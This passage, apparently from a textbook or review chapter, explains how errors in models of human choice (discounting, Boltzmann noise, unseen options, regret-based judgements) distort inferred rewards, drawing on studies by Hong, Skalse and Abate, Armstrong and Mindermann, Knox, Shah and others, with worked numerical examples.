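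Language models can also respond to context without special training on human choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 general-purpose models 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They varied the context to suggest pleasure or practicality, for instance by presenting the purchase as a treat or as routine.

They took their predictions from a theory by Bordalo and colleagues, in which a product's value is

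u = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

According to the theory, a context that suggests pleasure raises the weight on quality, α_Q, relative to the weight on price, α_P. Like people, all 12 models chose the premium product more often in such contexts than in practical ones, on average more than twice as often. To see whether the weights had changed too, Sun and colleagues varied the prices and descriptions slightly and measured how strongly ten of the models responded. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and context. In 12% both changes were in the opposite direction, and in the remaining 62% only one was in the predicted direction. Larger models were not consistently closer to the human pattern, and step-by-step reasoning helped reliably only when the context stated explicitly what to focus on.

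The difference affects predictions about new prices. Suppose the premium jam is 2 units better and costs 2 units more, and both weights are 1 in a practical context, so the two jams are equally attractive. If a farm shop halves the weight on price, the premium jam's advantage becomes 2 − 1 = 1, and the logistic rule gives it a 73% share. A model that adds a fixed bonus of 1 to premium products in farm shops also predicts 73%. But if the price difference rises to 4, the model with the halved price weight predicts 50%, and the model with the fixed bonus predicts 27%.

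Sun and colleagues compared the language models' answers with the theory and earlier studies of people, without asking people the same questions. Their results show that the models depart from the theory's predictions, but not how closely people would have followed those predictions on the same products.

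## How an error in the human model becomes an error in the inferred reward

In reward inference, a learner, usually a computer program, uses a model of how people choose to find the goals that would make their recorded choices most likely. The learner holds this model fixed, so any mistake in the model becomes an error in the inferred goals. Researchers disagree about how large that error can be, and theorems from two groups appear to support opposite conclusions.

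### Maximum-likelihood reward inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, set the problem up as follows. A person passes through a series of states s, such as positions on a map, and takes an action a in each. A reward function gives the worth of each action to them, and θ stands for the unknown numbers in that function. The person's policy is the probability of each action in each state. The learner assumes a policy π(a | s; θ) and picks the θ that makes the n recorded actions most likely, which means minimising the average loss

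L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The assumed policy is usually the Boltzmann rule, applied to the total of an action's immediate and later rewards. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its size, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient people. The learner takes γ, the consistency parameter β and the effects of each action as given, and can adjust only θ.

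### Mistaking impatience for a lack of interest

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 in five steps. The later reward is worth 10 × 0.5⁵ = 0.31 to them, so they take the reward of 1 now. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95, and that people always take the better option, infers that the later reward r satisfies r × 0.95⁵ < 1, so r < 1.29.

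The learner then has to choose for this person between the same item, which is worth 10, and an equally near item that it correctly values at 2. It picks the item worth 2. This is a mistake whether or not impatience is irrational, because the wait is the same for both and the person would have picked the item worth 10.

Allowing for noise in the person's choices does not remove the error. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, they take the immediate reward 66.5% of the time. The learner, assuming the same β, matches that figure by setting r to 0.40. More observations of this choice would narrow the estimate around 0.40 without correcting it. In general, the inferred value is the true value multiplied by (true γ / assumed γ)ᵗ.

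| Person's discount factor | Assumed discount factor | Delay in steps | Inferred value of a reward worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 5 | 248 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | 13.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 50 | 149 |

The last two rows have the same small error in the discount factor. It inflates the reward by less than a third over five steps and about fifteenfold over fifty steps.

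Varying the delay can reveal the problem. If the reward of 10 were one step away, the person would wait for it 98% of the time, but a learner that infers a value of 0.40 would predict 35%. No single value of r fits both delays. A more flexible reward function might fit both, for instance by giving the item a different value in each place. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under the maximum-entropy model, a version of the Boltzmann rule for sequences of actions, every behaviour that gives each action some chance of occurring has a reward function that explains it. So a perfect fit is not evidence that the learner has inferred the person's actual reward.

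### When a small error in the model stays small

Hong and colleagues asked whether the error in θ shrinks as the human model improves. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's true action probabilities P and the assumed ones Q:

KL = Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/Q(a)]

The divergence is zero when the model and the person agree. It is about 0.02 if the person chooses 60/40 and the model predicts 50/50. In the discounting example, with r at its true value of 10, the person takes the immediate reward 66.5% of the time and the model predicts 0.1%, so the divergence is 3.85.

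Their instability theorem covers problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model, any dataset and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a true policy that stays within the limit in every state and for every reward, yet makes the squared error in θ more than half its largest possible value. The theorem holds even if every recorded action is the person's most likely one.

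In one illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more if θ is near 1, and low numbers earn more if it is near 0. The learner sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But when θ is near 0, this person overvalues a tiny interval around 1, which makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers there than the Boltzmann rule implies. The true θ can therefore be near 0. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the divergence between the person's actual behavior and the Boltzmann rule is only about 0.006.

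By the same numbers, this should rarely happen, because the person would pick a number in that interval about three times in 10,000. The learner went wrong because its only observation was a very unlikely one. Hong and colleagues make a similar point and add that their proof places the person's bias at exactly the actions in the dataset.

Their stability theorem excludes such cases by requiring strong log-concavity. If θ is a single number, this means that a graph of ln π(a | s; θ) against θ curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive constant c. The theorem then states that

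expected (θ̂ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here θ̂ is the learner's estimate and θ* is the true value. The divergence is calculated at θ* and averaged over the states the person visits, so errors in states the person never visits do not affect it.

With unlimited data, the reasoning is short:

- The loss L is lowest at θ̂, and log-concavity makes it rise by at least (c/2)(θ̂ − θ*)² between there and θ*.
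- The loss at θ* exceeds the lowest loss that any model could achieve by exactly the average divergence, so it cannot exceed the loss at θ̂ by more than that.
- Therefore (c/2)(θ̂ − θ*)² is at most the average divergence.

This version requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, which a designer can check in advance. Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's true policy is log-concave.

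Log-concavity fails when an action makes sense for both low and high values of θ but not for those in between. In one counterexample, a person at the centre of a 3×3 grid should move up only if θ is below 4 or above 6. An upward move is then evidence for two separate ranges of θ, and a small error in the human model could determine which one the learner infers.

Even when the condition holds, the bound may be too loose to be useful. In the discounting example, if r must lie between 0 and 10, c is about 0.0007 and the theorem limits the squared error to about 11,000. The actual squared error is 92, and it cannot exceed 100. The constant c is small because, at high values of r, the assumed model gives a probability of almost 1 that the person will wait, so changing r barely alters its predictions.

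Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. It is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the limit is 40, ten times the divergence in the discounting example. So the guarantee improves in proportion as the gap closes, but it starts from a very weak level when people are patient.

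### Simulated biases and ten human players

Their experiments gave more encouraging results than these worst-case limits. One set used three small grids in which a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava squares trapped anyone who entered them, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The simulated person either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. The learner had to infer the goal's value while assuming the person had neither bias. As the bias grew, so did the divergence and the error in the inferred value, but small divergences always went with small errors.

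The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observed actions. The simulated players either misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' pooled actions and treated it as the true human policy. The learner's model of the human began as a near-optimal player. As the researchers mixed in more of the imitation policy, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

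These experiments show that reward inference need not be fragile, but they were run under favourable conditions. Each had only one unknown number, so the learner could not explain a bias by changing many rewards at once. In the human experiment, the model also moved directly towards the policy treated as the truth. A researcher who replaces one imperfect theory with another cannot do that. Nor does a falling upper limit on the error guarantee that the error itself falls at every step.

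### What each standard model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which errors a learner can make and still be guaranteed a good result. Suppose a person with true reward R behaves according to g(R), while the learner assumes a different model f. With unlimited data, the learner infers some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). For f to be robust to this error, every such R′ must be close enough to R. The definition also requires that f would identify the reward closely enough if it were correct, and that f can produce every behaviour that g can.

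Skalse and Abate use two criteria for how close R′ is to R. The weaker requires R′ and R to have the same best policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table shows when each standard model meets these criteria.

| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality: people always act optimally | Never, if the model is wrong | Never |
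| Boltzmann rule | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only if the sole error is in β |
| Causal entropy maximisation | If the behaviour is what the model would produce for some reward with the same best policies | Only if the sole error is in the weight on randomness |

An error in β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. If a learner assumes that people are twice as consistent as they are, it infers rewards half as large but still ranks policies the same way. When Thomas and colleagues compared online workers with laboratory participants, they estimated a multiplier of 0.624 on the log-odds. A learner that ignored this multiplier would underestimate all the workers' values by 38% but still rank those values correctly.

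The difference between the two standards matters when the best option becomes unavailable. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 1, and a person picks the best one 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all three. They choose the best option about 87% of the time and each of the others about 7%. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule correctly identifies the best option, but it gives the other two the same score. If the best option sells out, those scores give the learner no basis for choosing the 9 over the 1.

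None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of actions, even by the weaker standard. The reason is that very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour under one discount factor and different behaviour under another. Suppose someone can go straight to an exit for a reward of 1 or pass through a side room and earn nothing. They go straight. Now consider another reward function that also pays 950 for entering the side room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it:

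- With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty counts for 950 at the moment of choice. The changes cancel, so the person behaves exactly as before.
- With a discount factor of 0.94, the penalty counts for only 940. The detour is now worth 10, so it beats the direct route.

Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95, it can't rule out the strange function from the observed behaviour. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.94, that function misrepresents their preferences.

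Errors about the effects of actions work in a similar way. In an example from a later paper, a person who tries to move right on slippery ground goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability one third. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, while another might give 2 for each diagonal move and −1 for the straight one. Both average 1 on slippery ground, so we can't tell from the person's behaviour there which function is correct. On firm ground, where every move goes straight, the first function gives 1 for moving right and the second gives −1.

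### From exact equivalence to a measure of distance

Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish slight errors from serious ones. It suggests that nearly correct discount factors would presumably lead to nearly correct policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this is not guaranteed without further assumptions.

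It measures the difference between two reward functions by their STARC distance. To calculate this, one removes the parts of each function that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scales what remains to the same length, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. The STARC distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that acting on the wrong reward function loses little relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

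If the assumed discount factor or effects of actions are even slightly wrong, the papers' standard models cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. A distance of 0.5 is hardly better than learning nothing about what the person wants.

Small inaccuracies in the observed behaviour can be equally damaging. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, someone who prefers A to B by 0.004 chooses A 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.9% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that people who are almost indifferent to everything are not a serious worry, but they prove that requiring the reward function to have a minimum overall size would not solve the problem, because a function can be large in parts that never affect a choice and still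 be almost flat in the parts that do.

### Why the two analyses disagree

The disagreement comes partly from the measure of error. Hong and colleagues use the squared straight-line distance between the true and inferred numbers. The table compares the unsquared distance with the STARC distance for a choice between two items available at once.

| Case | True values | Inferred values | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
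|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient person, learner assumes patience | 1 and 10 | 1 and 0.40 | 9.6 | 1 |
| Patient person, learner assumes impatience | 1 and 10 | 1 and 248 | 238 | 0 |
| Nearly indifferent person | 0.004 and 0 | 0 and 0.004 | 0.006 | 1 |

The second case is by far the worst by the straight-line distance, although the learner would still choose the right item. The third case is a complete failure by the STARC distance, although the person would barely notice the wrong choice. STARC is the better guide to whether a learner will choose as the person would, but the straight-line distance is more informative about how much is at stake when the scale of the rewards means something.

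The assumptions matter more than the measure. Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the data best, which rules out the side-room example, where very different rewards fit equally well. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. But their own definition is a worst case, since a model fails if the learner might confuse a single pair of reward functions, even if the learner would do well for almost every reward that people actually have.

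In the side-room example, the learner has to infer rewards of 950 and −1,000 to explain why someone walked straight to an exit for a reward of 1. A learner biased toward small or simple reward functions would be unlikely to infer them. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards could remove such counterexamples, provided the true reward remains among those allowed. So the optimistic results are most relevant when the reward function has a few unknown numbers and the data determine all of them. A learner with thousands of adjustable rewards and no good basis for favouring some over others is closer to the pessimistic case.

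Unlimited data would not solve the problem, because the results of Skalse and Abate apply even to a learner that knows the person's policy exactly. Hong and colleagues' instability theorem, by contrast, depends on an unrepresentative dataset. Neither group tested the theories of risky choice that fit people best. Skalse and Abate's summary for general readers, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), lists prospect theory among the models still to be analysed, along with hyperbolic discounting, in which people are especially impatient about short delays.

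The 2024 paper also shows that a model of the Boltzmann or causal-entropy type is robust exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with a slightly different reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It finds that if a reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. This result doesn't help in the discounting example, where the reward that explains the behaviour is 0.40 and the true one is 10. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from tasks where the reward is known.

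### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A learner that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

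Suppose the cheaper packet is worth 2 more to the shopper, who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. On trips when they notice both packets, they buy the cheaper one 88% of the time. If they notice the cheaper one on only 30% of trips, and otherwise buy the flashy one, they buy the cheaper one on 26% of trips. The learner, which assumes they always notice both, infers that the flashy packet is worth 1.02 more. It ranks the packets in the wrong order unless the shopper notices the cheaper one on at least 57% of trips.

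This problem is less likely when someone compares two outputs side by side, as in much language-model training, because the learner knows which two outputs the person saw. When a person demonstrates a task, the learner has to guess what else they could have done.

Freedman and colleagues simulated wrong guesses about which routes a person considers, using four 20×20 grids. A simulated person picked the best route among those they considered, and the learner used that choice to update its estimates of the penalties for lava and time. The learner's assumed set of routes always included the route the person picked. For each type of error, the researchers ran 24 pairs of route sets and measured regret, the reward lost compared with a learner given the true set. Negative regret means that the wrong assumption happened to help.

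| Learner's assumed set | Did the person consider the best route? | Usual effect on confidence | Average regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits some routes the person considered | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 | – |
| Adds routes the person did not consider | Yes | Not confident enough | −0.04 | – |
| Omits some and adds others | Yes | Too confident | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Adds routes the person did not consider | No | Not confident enough | 0.23 | 1.64 |
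| Omits some and adds others | No | No clear tendency | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most of these errors did not change what the learner did. The averages in the first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the person's set with the learner's turns one type of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would pick the same route from either set, and both assignments are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. Individual errors can still cause high regret.

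The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst route in the learner's set. In one case, the person had only two routes to choose from, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route the person had rejected. The learner therefore inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, when the person actually wanted a short walk with as little lava as possible.

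Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt, since this makes the most damaging type of error less likely. But a larger set can also mislead the learner, as in the peanut example and their one experiment with a realistic bias. In that simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner's set also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person took a long route through some lava because they had not thought of this alternative. The learner assumed they had rejected it and inferred their preferences very inaccurately, with a regret of 0.67.

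## Repairing the human model by better theory, joint learning or rater training

When people do not choose as a model assumes, researchers have tried three repairs: correcting the theory, having the learner estimate people's biases along with their goals, and training people to answer as the model assumes. All three have improved the inferred rewards in some experiments. But each depends on a judgement about which choices express what a person wants, and researchers cannot make that judgement from the choices alone.

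### Writing a known bias into the model

In the earlier discounting example, the learner valued an item worth 10 at 0.40 because its model treated an impatient person as patient. With the person's actual discount factor, its estimate would approach the true value as it received data on more choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, included false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in the human model and used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's biases and preferences together.

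Suppose someone walks past an open café to a noodle bar that turns out to be closed. The obvious explanation is that they like noodles and didn't know the bar was closed, but a learner can reach it only if its model allows for false beliefs instead of assuming the person knew about the closure.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain why people change their minds as a reward comes closer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically choose the $110, but 30 days later they sometimes prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day. If a reward t days away is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.2t, the $100 is worth $14.29 at first and the $110 is worth $15.28. Thirty days later they are worth $100 and $91.67. An ordinary discount factor cannot produce this reversal,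 because the extra day always reduces the later reward by the same proportion.

Correcting for the wrong bias can make matters worse. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

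When the learner models a person's bias correctly, however, irrational behaviour can reveal more about the person's goals than optimal behaviour does, as Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021). One of their examples has two rewards, worth 1 and 4, and a hole nearby. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't infer anything about the rewards from the move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer which one is larger.

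Impatience can be informative in the same way. Suppose a learner has to infer whether a reward five steps away is worth 20 or 30 to someone who could have a reward of 1 now, and the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, they would almost always wait in either case, so their choices would rarely distinguish the two values. With a discount factor of 0.5, they would wait 41% of the time for the 20 and 48% of the time for the 30, so a few hundred choices would usually be enough to tell the values apart.

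### Judging decisions instead of adding up rewards

AI systems that act over several steps often learn from comparisons. A person looks at two short stretches of behaviour, called trajectory segments, and picks the better one. The usual human model adds up the rewards in each segment and applies the Bradley–Terry rule to the two sums. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable effects, it is

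regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

V is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given position. The probability of preferring segment A to segment B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. Path A takes two steps towards the destination, and path B takes two steps away from it. Both paths have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50/50 split. The best possible total from the start is −5. After path A, the best total is still −2 − 3 = −5, so the regret is zero. After path B, the best total is −2 − 7 = −9, so the regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer path A 98% of the time.

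Summed reward can also leave the goal undetermined. If each step earned 1 instead of costing 1, both sums would rise to +2. The model's predictions for every pair of equal-length segments would stay the same, but the best plan would be never to arrive. A learner that uses this model therefore cannot determine from such comparisons whether the person wants the van to reach its destination or avoid it. Knox and colleagues prove that if people instead judge by regret, and the learner has unlimited comparisons of all possible segments, it will infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

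Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from people and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to better behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) reported more recent figures in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on such comparisons). In their four control groups on tasks with predictable effects, 56% to 73% of answers agreed with the regret rule, compared with 49% to 60% for summed reward.

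The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in an unfamiliar field. It also assumes that they judge the decision itself and not how it happened to turn out, so that buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the question they are asked.

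A learner that assumes people compare total reward can sometimes succeed even when they judge by regret. Knox and colleagues showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that such a learner infers how much worse each action is than the best one available and treats that penalty as the reward. Avoiding the penalties produces good behaviour on the map the learner was trained on. But if a road closes, a detour that used to be a mistake may become the best route, and the learner would still penalise it.

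### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

All of these repairs require a researcher to know the bias in advance. A more ambitious approach is to learn both the bias and the reward from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this is impossible without further assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A learner sees only the behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She has a strong hand, but her opponent Bob is playing so confidently that he may hold the one hand that beats it. She may want money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he is so confident. The two rewards are exact opposites,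 and both explain the call.

The general argument uses a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour. This planner fits the data perfectly whatever reward function it is paired with. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever an assistant then does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half of the worst loss possible.

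One might hope to exclude such explanations by preferring simple ones, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Their argument has three steps:

- Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour. This takes only a short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
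- A program that describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to become one of the absurd pairs in the first three rows of the table below. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be.
- The intended pair contains more information than the behaviour does, because it also specifies which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. It is therefore probably more complex than the absurd pairs.

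| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | They want nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They never make a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They always do what they least want |
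| The intended planner, reversed | The intended reward, reversed | They want the opposite of what they seem to want |

The last pair is about as complex as the intended one, since it adds only two minus signs. Favoring simpler pairs therefore doesn't even distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

The first two steps are proved for programming languages that can express basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgements about rationality differ between cultures and people, and within one person over time, so behaviour alone is unlikely to determine them. They add that nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving a person's goals from their behaviour. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or what counts as reasonable behaviour, which nobody can derive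 from observation.

### Adding assumptions to make joint learning possible

Shah and colleagues tested how well a learner does with a few such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They then added either the assumption that the person is close to optimal or the assumption that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

Their learner represented the planner with a neural network. When they assumed near-optimal behaviour, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together. When they assumed some goals were known, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000.

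The experiment used simulated people. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about the risk of slipping, or hyperbolic discounters who did or did not foresee their own temptations. Each type had a consistent version and a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. They moved around 14×14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties.

The researchers then had an optimal planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available true reward it earned. They also tested how often each human model predicted a person's actions after the walls had moved. The table averages their results over the types of person.

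| Human model | Reward earned, consistent people | Reward earned, noisy people | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 86.6% | 47.4% | 58.8% |
| Network that assumes the Boltzmann rule | 74.6% | 84.8% | 59.4% |
| Network trained on tasks with known goals | 86.6% | 92.5% | 60.0% |
| Network learned jointly with the rewards, starting from optimal behaviour | 87.0% | 85.8% | 61.2% |
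| Network learned jointly with the rewards, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 69.1% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal choices | 95.8% | 48.1% | 24.1% |

Across all types of people, the two learners with extra assumptions earned 89.5% and 86.4% of the available reward, compared with 79.7% for a fixed Boltzmann rule and 67.0% for a fixed assumption of optimality. Learning the bias therefore helped when the researchers did not know how noisy or biased a person was.

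For consistent people, though, an exact calculation that ignored every bias did better than any of the networks. The networks only approximate planning, and this hurt performance more than ignoring the biases did. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to shrink this loss. The task also made biases less harmful than they might be elsewhere, because a learner could do nearly as well as possible just by finding the best square and staying there.

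The assumptions may be hard to satisfy outside a simulation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Thousands of tasks with known goals are also hard to find. Researchers can create some by paying people to collect points, but they must then assume that people show the same biases when they pursue their own goals.

### Predicting choices and identifying preferences

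In this experiment, the model that predicted people's actions best inferred the worst rewards. Without the optimal starting point, the jointly learned network predicted 69% of actions, but pursuing its inferred rewards earned almost none of the available reward. The exact calculation predicted only 24% of actions, yet for consistent people its inferred rewards earned nearly all of the available reward. Several actions are often equally good, which helps explain its low accuracy. A model can predict actions well with the wrong reward, as long as its planner and reward together produce the right behaviour, but it needs the right reward to help someone.

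The same problem arises with the gamble that offers an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Someone with a loss aversion of 2.25 will usually refuse it. Losing money may really be 2.25 times as bad for them as gaining the same amount is good. Or they may be overreacting, and would value gains and losses equally on reflection. Both explanations predict the same choice for every gamble, so a larger dataset of choices cannot show which is right. But an assistant that invests for this person should refuse the bet if the first is right, and has good reason to accept it if the second is.

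This applies to every model that researchers fit to choices, including the networks trained on choices13k and the language model Centaur. A more accurate model better predicts what a person will do, but an assistant that treats that prediction as a guide to what the person wants will also reproduce the person's mistakes.

When a person takes a guaranteed $10 over a guaranteed $11, almost anyone would blame inattention, but that conclusion relies on an assumption from outside the data that people prefer more money to less. In other cases, people disagree about what the mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Asking people which of their choices they endorse provides new evidence, but their answers can depend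 on when and how a researcher asks.

### Training people to follow the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left the human model as it was and tried to change how people answer. Their participants first learned the rules of a delivery game. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and it paid small costs for driving. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long. The researchers tried to move their answers towards either summed reward or regret in several ways:

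- They displayed each path's summed reward or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the figure.
- They taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. They then asked, for example, which path had the highest score so far.
- They gave the same training, but followed it with comparisons from a new game about a spaceship with different rewards.
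- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others had to say which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the target rule, first for the control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Target: summed reward | Target: regret |
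|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then switch games | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying or teaching a rule clearly affected participants' answers within the same game. In a new game, only the training in summed reward still worked. Participants trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and to calculate regret, which may explain the difference. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for summed reward. In another version of the game, which had random tunnels, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved answers towards its intended rule.

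The results of the smaller experiments are less certain than their significance tests suggest. The tests treat all answers as independent, although each person gave about 50. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording.

Closer agreement with the rule did not always produce a better reward function. People trained in summed reward followed it more closely, but the learner still rarely inferred rewards that led to near-optimal driving. It had too few comparisons in which one path ended early, so it could not determine whether each step should add or subtract points. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results. In the spaceship game, training in regret did not increase agreement with the rule, but the learner inferred better rewards from the answers.

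One objection to this approach is that it measures compliance. Someone who has been taught to pick the higher score, and is then asked which score is higher, is doing arithmetic and may not be expressing a preference. The participants' own views support this concern. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained in summed reward rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained in regret. The summed-reward group followed the rule in three-quarters of their answers despite considerable doubts about it.

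Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply, in effect, that they want to change only how people turn their goals into answers, not the goals themselves. In the game they can check this, because they taught everyone the true rewards and can compare them with the inferred ones. This check isn't possible when people judge by their own values. If a rule omits something a person cares about, training them to follow it will remove that concern from the data, and the omission will be harder to notice because the rule will fit their answers better.

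Even without such training, answers may reflect more than a person's own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

Training raters or rewording questions could also help a learner if it made clear which judgement each answer expresses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different rules. Answers about outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers about decisions that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

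## The Bradley–Terry rule as the human model in language-model training

Developers who train a language model on people's judgements usually ask raters which of two responses they prefer, then use the Bradley–Terry rule to infer how good each response is. They do this with a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The network can represent almost any pattern of scores, but developers choose the formula that converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other, and training does not change that formula.

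### From comparisons to a training loss

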